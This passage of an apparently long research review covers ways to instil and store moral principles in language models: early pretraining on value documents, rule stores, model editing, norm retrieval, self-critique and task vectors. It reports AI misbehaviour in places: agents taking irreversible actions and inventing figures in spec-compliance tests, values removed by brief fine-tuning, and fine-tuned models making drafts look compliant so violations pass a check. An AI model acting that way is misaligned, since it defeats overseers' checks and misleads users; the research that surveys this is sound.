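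Tice and colleagues found much less advantage in starting early. After fine-tuning, a model that saw the documents throughout pretraining chose the harmful option 13.2 per cent of the time, compared with 15.2 per cent for a model that saw them only in a final extra stage, with about a tenth as many synthetic tokens. Both this result and that of Minder and colleagues could be right, because Tice and colleagues used questions that closely resembled the documents, whereas Minder and colleagues found the largest benefit of an early start on harder and less familiar questions.

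Even values inserted from the start depend on later training. At the end of pretraining, the model with early comments scored 52.1 per cent on questions about the constitution and the plain model scored 49.3 per cent, not a significant difference. After fine-tuning on answers written in the same voice as the comments, the two models scored 66.7 and 55.2 per cent respectively. When the fine-tuning used ordinary answers, the early comments gave no comparable benefit in the dilemmas.

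Further training on chemistry texts then weakened the values of every model, though they remained stronger in the models with early comments. It also raised the success rate of one set of harmful requests from about 2 per cent to between 20 and 60 per cent. Mixing 3,000 of the earlier safety examples with the 60,000 chemistry examples largely reversed both effects. An engineer editing a finished model can use this remedy, but starting from the first token would require pretraining the model again.

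### Arguments from users

A user's argument should sometimes change the verdict. With a threshold of five, Mara must drive her brother even if four hikers need the car. If the user adds that two more hikers need it, the difference in numbers rises from three to five and she no longer has to drive him. If the user only insists that four is plenty, the verdict should stay the same. A test that counts every change of verdict as a failure would penalise a model for applying the principle correctly.

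The implanted facts that Slocum and colleagues tested mostly held up in debate, but there is less evidence about principles. Baines and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Desiree Cho and others in which training on documents about a constitution helped in several settings, but less when the model had to resist active pressure. Reinforcement learning may help more. *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (2026) describes a model rewarded for beneficial behaviour in many domains. It was better than a comparable model at resisting prompts that pushed it towards harm, and prompts could still steer it towards beneficial behaviour.

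In the broadest test of commercial models under pressure, Jakkli, Rajamanoharan and Nanda tested whether models follow Anthropic's constitution and OpenAI's Model Spec. They split the constitution into 205 testable statements and the Model Spec into 197. An AI agent then created multi-turn conversations designed to make a model violate these statements, and the researchers searched separately for failures in single answers. They checked the suspect conversations against the relevant document.

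Newer models committed far fewer violations. The violation rate for Anthropic's document fell from 15.0 per cent in Claude Sonnet 4 to 2.0 per cent in Sonnet 4.6. For OpenAI's, it fell from 11.7 per cent in GPT-4o to 3.6 per cent in GPT-5.2, and the severity of the worst violation fell from 10 to 7 on a ten-point scale. Most of the remaining failures involved models playing a character when a user asked whether they were an AI, agents taking irreversible actions, or models inventing precise figures.

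Jakkli and colleagues could not tell whether the improvement came from training on the documents, from better training in general, or from models recognising that they were being tested. A violation rate under pressure also doesn't show whether the model abandoned a principle or never had it. To find out, researchers would have to give the model the same case with and without an argument against the principle. They would also need a version with the same number of neutral messages in place of the argument, because a long conversation might weaken a principle even if nobody argues against it.

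## Keeping the principle in a store, a prompt or a detachable adapter

Further training can't erase a principle stored outside the weights. An engineer could write the promise principle in a text file and have software place it before every question about promises. To raise the threshold from three to five, the engineer would then change one word in the file, without having to find the threshold inside a network.

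### The case for a separate store

Friedrich, Stammer and colleagues (2022), in *Revision Transformers*, made the first full case for treating moral values this way. Their argument has three premises:

1. Moral values differ between people and change over time.
2. A network's weights hold values diffusely, and changing them takes expensive training.
3. People can read a separate store, correct one entry in it, or exchange the whole store for another.

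They conclude that a system should keep some of its values outside the weights.

The first premise is true of many norms, but people disagree far more about flying on holiday than about murder. Friedrich and colleagues accept that users should not be able to overwrite certain values, and suggest that changing those values should require an organised update of the weights. So the premise supports keeping a norm in a store only if the developer is willing to let users differ on it.

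The second premise is weaker than it was in 2022, because LoRA has made training much cheaper. The evidence that values are diffuse is also mixed. Ripa and Davies inferred diffuseness from LoRA's success on reworded moral judgements, which has simpler explanations. *How Do LLMs Distinguish Normative Ethical Frameworks Internally?* examined 13 models and found that the moral signal they use occupies only a few dimensions of the hidden states. Each of six moral systems has its own direction there, but one system's direction can partly substitute for another's. However, the argument requires only that engineers can't reliably change one value without disturbing others, whether or not values are diffuse, and the steering experiments on workplace values support that.

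The third premise holds for a short text. *Align on the Fly* (2023), which developed the idea under the name "externalized alignment", used a store of 957,778 rules. More than 99 per cent were Chinese laws and regulations, and the rest came from school textbooks, professional codes and a collection of social norms. Retrieving rules from this store improved most of the 15 models tested. Anyone can look up a rule, but nobody could read them all to check for contradictions. Reading the store also shows what the software gives the model but not how the model uses it.

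### The Revision Transformer

The Revision Transformer combines a language model, whose weights stay fixed, with a store of statements. A second model converts the user's question q and each stored statement r into vectors e_q and e_r. The software then selects the statements whose vectors are similar enough to the question's:

C = {r : cos(e_r, e_q) > t}

In the main experiments, the similarity threshold t was 0.875, which corresponds to an angle of about 29 degrees. The software puts the most similar statement in front of the question and passes both to the language model. If no statement is similar enough, the software tells the user and asks for one. Users can also respond to a bad answer by adding, changing or deleting an entry.

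Friedrich and colleagues illustrate this with air travel. The store contains the statement "Aircrafts pollute the environment", and the user asks three questions:

| Question | Cosine | Answer without the statement | Answer with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do aircraft pollute the environment? | 0.94 | No | Yes |
| Are aircraft bad for the environment? | 0.90 | No | Yes |
| What is the fastest way to New York? | 0.69 | A direct flight | Flying |

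The first two questions pass the threshold. The third doesn't, but Friedrich and colleagues supplied the statement anyway to show that the model could disregard it. In another example, the software places "Traveling by plane is bad for the environment" before the question "Should I travel by plane?". This statement works as a contributory standard, because it counts against flying but doesn't settle whether someone may fly to see a dying parent. The model still has to rely on its weights to decide how much the statement matters.

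The main test used a model called T0 and the Commonsense Norm Bank, a large collection of moral judgements whose examples stood in for users' corrections. Accuracy was 0.63 without a store and 0.86 with all 398,468 training examples in it. Friedrich and colleagues then kept only the 29,825 examples that helped the model answer a separate set of questions correctly, which left accuracy at 0.86. Adding about 3,000 entries for questions that the smaller store couldn't handle raised accuracy to 0.91, with a total of 32,912 entries, about a twelfth of the full store. The full store also raised the accuracy of Bloom, a model with 176 billion parameters, from 0.71 to 0.90.

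Most of these entries are closer to verdicts than to principles. The system resembles a lookup table that tolerates differences in wording, and it was most accurate when the store contained an entry very similar to the question. Raising the promise threshold would therefore mean rewriting every verdict that depended on it.

The Revision Transformer usually supplied one statement at a time, but current models can read prompts as long as a book and follow the instructions in them. So an engineer can now store the principle itself, with its exceptions and reasons, instead of thousands of verdicts on individual cases.

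### Deciding which cases an edit covers

A fixed similarity threshold is a crude way to set the scope of an edit. SERAC, which Mitchell, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *Memory-Based Model Editing at Scale*, introduced, trains a classifier to do this instead. For each stored edit z and new question x, the classifier estimates the probability g(z, x) that the edit applies. If z* is the edit with the highest probability, the system's answer is:

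h(z*, x) if g(z*, x) ≥ 0.5, and f(x) otherwise

Here f is the original model, and h is a separate model trained to answer as if the edit were true. An edit that makes Boris Johnson the British prime minister should also change the answer to "Is Theresa May the prime minister?" On a test that included questions like this, SERAC succeeded 91 per cent of the time and the next best method 52 per cent. An edit can also describe an attitude. With "Topic: vaccines, sentiment: positive" in the store, a small chatbot that had expressed distrust of vaccines began to praise them.

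Most of SERAC's errors came from judging scope. In a fact-checking test, the classifier correctly excluded 99 per cent of unrelated claims, but only 71 per cent of claims that were closely related to an edit but outside its scope. Mitchell and colleagues suggest that numbers are part of the problem, because a vector for a whole sentence may not reliably distinguish 105,000 deaths from 111,000, or three hikers from four. A classifier that read the edit and the question together, instead of comparing a separate vector for each, reduced unwanted changes in this test from 25 per cent to between 7 and 10 per cent.

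SERAC also applies only one edit at a time. This keeps edits from interfering with one another, but it also means the system cannot weigh "keep promises" against "never reveal a user's secret". Every question within an edit's scope goes to the side model, which may be much less capable than the original. Mitchell and colleagues tried putting the edit in the original model's prompt instead, but success on the harder questions fell from 91 to 28 per cent.

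Larger models could use an edit given in the prompt, but applied it too widely. Zheng, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Can We Edit Factual Knowledge by In-Context Learning?*, gave GPT-J a new fact and then asked about similar subjects that the fact did not concern. The old answers were still correct for these subjects, but the model preferred them in only 38 per cent of cases. The researchers then added 32 worked examples of other edits to the prompt. "Copy" examples repeat a new fact, "update" examples apply it to a reworded question, and "retain" examples show a related question whose answer stays the same. These examples raised the figure to 77 per cent, close to the 79 per cent for ROME, which edits the weights.

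For the promise principle, the most useful "retain" examples would be cases of theft and promises that fall just short of the threshold. But *Dynamic Retriever for In-Context Knowledge Editing via Policy Optimization* (2025) warns that too many unhelpful examples can make a model revert to the old answer in its weights.

### Finding the right rule

When the depot manager asks the bus company's assistant to plan the school run, the request doesn't mention a secret or an illness. A similarity search could easily miss the relevant confidentiality rule because the request's wording is closer to a rule about timetables.

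Han, Yeom and Kim (2026), in *IREA*, measured how often this happens. They took 1,466 stories about everyday moral conflicts and had a language model write a norm for each. An ordinary similarity search ranked the right norm first for only 21 per cent of the stories. Their method has a language model rewrite both the story and the norm as a situation and a behaviour, such as "a friend repeatedly treats you disrespectfully" and "avoiding the friend", and compares the rewritten versions. This raised the figure to 35 per cent. Both figures may slightly understate how often the search finds a suitable norm, since a norm written for one story can also suit another.

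Qwen2.5-7B then judged who was in the wrong, with different norms in its prompt:

| Norm in the prompt | Accuracy (per cent) |
|---|---|
| None | 57.8 |
| Most similar in wording | 63.8 |
| Most similar after rewriting | 67.9 |
| The one written for the story | 79.0 |

If a wrong norm made no difference, the ordinary search should have an accuracy of about 0.21 × 79.0 + 0.79 × 57.8 = 62.3 per cent, which is 4.5 percentage points higher than with no norm. The actual gain was 6.0 points. On this estimate, about three quarters of the benefit comes from the 21 per cent of cases where the search finds the right norm.

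Rule retrieval is also poor outside morality. Huang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Improve Rule Retrieval and Reasoning with Self-Induction and Relevance ReEstimate*, attribute this to the gap between concrete questions and abstract rules. *Beyond Factual Knowledge* (2026) found, with a store of 1,000 rules, that errors compound when a question needs several rules in succession. A question about a coerced promise is such a case if the store lists the exception separately from the rule, because the software has to find both.

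One reply is to use similarity to find candidate rules, but not to decide whether they apply. *From Events to Reasoning* (2026) describes a system for reasoning with explicit rules that works this way. Once the software finds a candidate with a similar meaning, it checks the rule's stated conditions, including units, times and exceptions. For the promise principle, it would check that somebody made a promise, count the people on each side and compare the difference with three. But the check relies on facts that a model has extracted from the text. If the model mistakes a room number for a head count, as two of Ji's models did, the software will use the wrong number when it applies the rule.

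A simpler reply to the similarity objection is that the software can skip the search and supply every principle each time, since a short set fits in the prompt of a current model. The objection then matters mainly for stores the size of a legal code.

### Following a rule in the prompt

Qwen was wrong about a fifth of the stories even when it was given the norm written for each one. Some of the labels may be disputable, but a model also has to interpret any norm it receives. One company rule in the *Align on the Fly* store requires employees to consider whether accepting a gift might suggest improper influence on business decisions, but gives no criteria for judging this. Two models could reach different verdicts from the same rule because their weights differ.

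Even ranking two values directly in the prompt does not always work. Agarwal and Choudhury (2026), in *Geometry of Values*, gave GPT-5-mini dilemmas in which one option favoured honesty and the other justice. In English, the model chose honesty 86 per cent of the time when the prompt ranked honesty first, and 27 per cent when it ranked justice first. In Hindi, the figures were 62 and 43 per cent, a difference of only 19 percentage points, compared with 59 in English. The model followed rankings of justice and autonomy much better, with at least 88 per cent accuracy in every language. Some of the failures may reflect poor test cases, because an automated check proposed changes to about a third of the dilemmas and the Hindi versions came from Google Translate.

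*Reflect* (Bell, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) has a model check its own answers against a list of principles. The model drafts an answer with the principles in its prompt, then scores the draft from 1 to 5 on each one. If any score is below 3, it writes a critique and revises the draft. In one example, a user asks where to buy a gun to protect their family. The draft scores 2 for considering all cultural perspectives, so the model adds a passage on how attitudes to guns differ.

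Bell and colleagues deliberately chose principles that the models had not been trained to follow, such as including a historical parallel from outside the West. They tested three models on two lists of principles, and violations fell in all six cases. The largest fall was from 47 to 13 per cent, in Claude Haiku 3.5, and the smallest was from 4.0 to 2.9 per cent, in Mistral-7B. On the longer list, GPT-4.1-mini used five times as many tokens as for the draft alone. GPT-4.1 judged the answers, and Bell and colleagues think it probably favoured those that named each principle.

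Reflect scores each principle separately, so it can detect that an answer violates one of them, but it has no rule for resolving conflicts between them. A reply that warns the depot manager might score 5 for preventing harm and 1 for keeping secrets. The model would then revise it, perhaps into a reply with the opposite scores. To avoid this, someone would have to write the priority into the principles, as the promise principle does with its threshold.

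### Adapters and task vectors

LoRA adapters are also detachable. If one bus depot wants its assistant to keep drivers' health problems from managers and another wants it to report them, a single base model could serve both. The software would identify the depot from the login and load its adapter, without needing to search for a similar rule. An engineer can swap an adapter as easily as a text file, but can't read it or correct one line, because it consists of numbers.

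Some researchers hope to combine such changes by arithmetic. A task vector is the difference between a model's weights after and before training on something:

Δ = θ_trained − θ₀

To combine two, an engineer adds both to the original weights, with numbers λ₁ and λ₂ that set the strength of each:

θ_new = θ₀ + λ₁Δ₁ + λ₂Δ₂

Suppose a model has only two weights, (1, 2). Training for honesty changes them to (1.5, 2), and training for justice changes them to (1, 1.6). These changes, called task vectors, are (0.5, 0) and (0, −0.4). Adding both to the original weights at full strength gives (1.5, 1.6). *Tangent Space Fine-Tuning for Directional Preference Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) presents adding task vectors as a way to adjust a model's behaviour for different users or settings. In practice the vectors may overlap. *Disentangling Consensus and Value-Specific Representations for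 Controllable Pluralistic Value Alignment of LLMs* reports that models trained separately on different values often end up very similar, so changing the strength of one value can shift the others.

Agarwal and Choudhury tested a narrower operation, reversing a preference between two values. They trained small Llama models on dilemmas that set honesty, justice and autonomy against one another in pairs. Subtracting the whole task vector for "honesty over justice" produced garbage, because the vector also contained what the model had learned about answering with "A" or "B". They therefore separated the two parts:

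1. Take two models trained on opposite preferences, such as justice over autonomy and autonomy over justice, and average their task vectors. The preferences should roughly cancel, leaving the part that concerns following instructions, Δ_instr.
2. Subtract from Δ₁, the vector for honesty over justice, its projection onto Δ_instr. What remains is the preference, Δ_pref.
3. Compute θ₀ + γ₁Δ_instr − γ₂Δ_pref, and search for the values of γ₁ and γ₂ that work best.

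For example, if the opposite vectors are (2, 0, 1) and (2, 0, −1), their average is (2, 0, 0). If Δ₁ is (1, 3, 0), its projection onto this average is (1, 0, 0), so Δ_pref is (0, 3, 0). With both γ₁ and γ₂ at 0.5, the weights change by (1, −1.5, 0), which keeps the instruction part and reverses the sign of the preference part.

This worked well in the 3-billion-parameter model. In nearly every case, the reversed model was at least 97 per cent as accurate as one trained directly on the reversed preference. The main exception was honesty against justice in Hindi. But the procedure requires three trained models to produce a fourth without training it, and the ranking it reverses is fixed, with no threshold or exceptions.

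Chaining preferences failed. If a model puts honesty over justice and justice over autonomy, combining the two vectors ought to put honesty over autonomy, but the results were close to random. The angles between the vectors suggest why. Suppose that each value had its own direction, h, j or a, and that these were perpendicular and of length one. The two preferences would be h − j and j − a, and their sum would be h − a, as intended. The cosine between them would be:

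(h − j)·(j − a) / (√2 × √2) = −1/2

This is an angle of 120 degrees, but Agarwal and Choudhury found that the vectors were nearly perpendicular. The two vectors therefore don't seem to share a justice component that could cancel out, and each probably encodes a separate habit of choosing rather than part of a common ranking.

### Removing the store

Whoever runs the model can delete a text file or unload an adapter in seconds. Friedrich and colleagues see this as a benefit because users could plug in their own store and rely less on a few technology companies. They also see the danger that somebody could reverse the meaning of an entry, and the software would still retrieve it because it is about the same subject.

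Keeping a principle in the weights gives it only limited protection. Khursheed and colleagues needed only 120 steps of training to make models with a constitution in their weights give harmful answers as often as the original model did. Anyone with access to the weights and a modest budget could do the same. When a company hosts the model, ordinary users can't delete the store or retrain the model, so the objection mostly concerns the company itself and anyone who breaks into its systems.

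Removing or corrupting the store also leaves the values from training in place. When Bell and colleagues replaced "harmlessness" with "harmfulness" in a list of principles, GPT-4.1-mini's tone became more combative, but it did not comply with the truly harmful requests and refused 12 per cent of all requests. The values from training would likewise limit the effect of a store written by a malicious user, or of a well-meaning correction that conflicted with them.

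A developer who worries about deletion can copy the store's effects into the weights. Bell and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1-mini on 1,664 answers that Reflect had revised. With no principles in the prompt, the model's average score for following them rose from 1.68 to 4.60 out of 5. The principles would now survive the file's deletion, but correcting the file would not be enough to change them. The fine-tuned models could also do worse than an ordinary model when running Reflect. Bell and colleagues suspect the models had learned to make their drafts look compliant, for instance by naming the principles, so that real violations passed the check.
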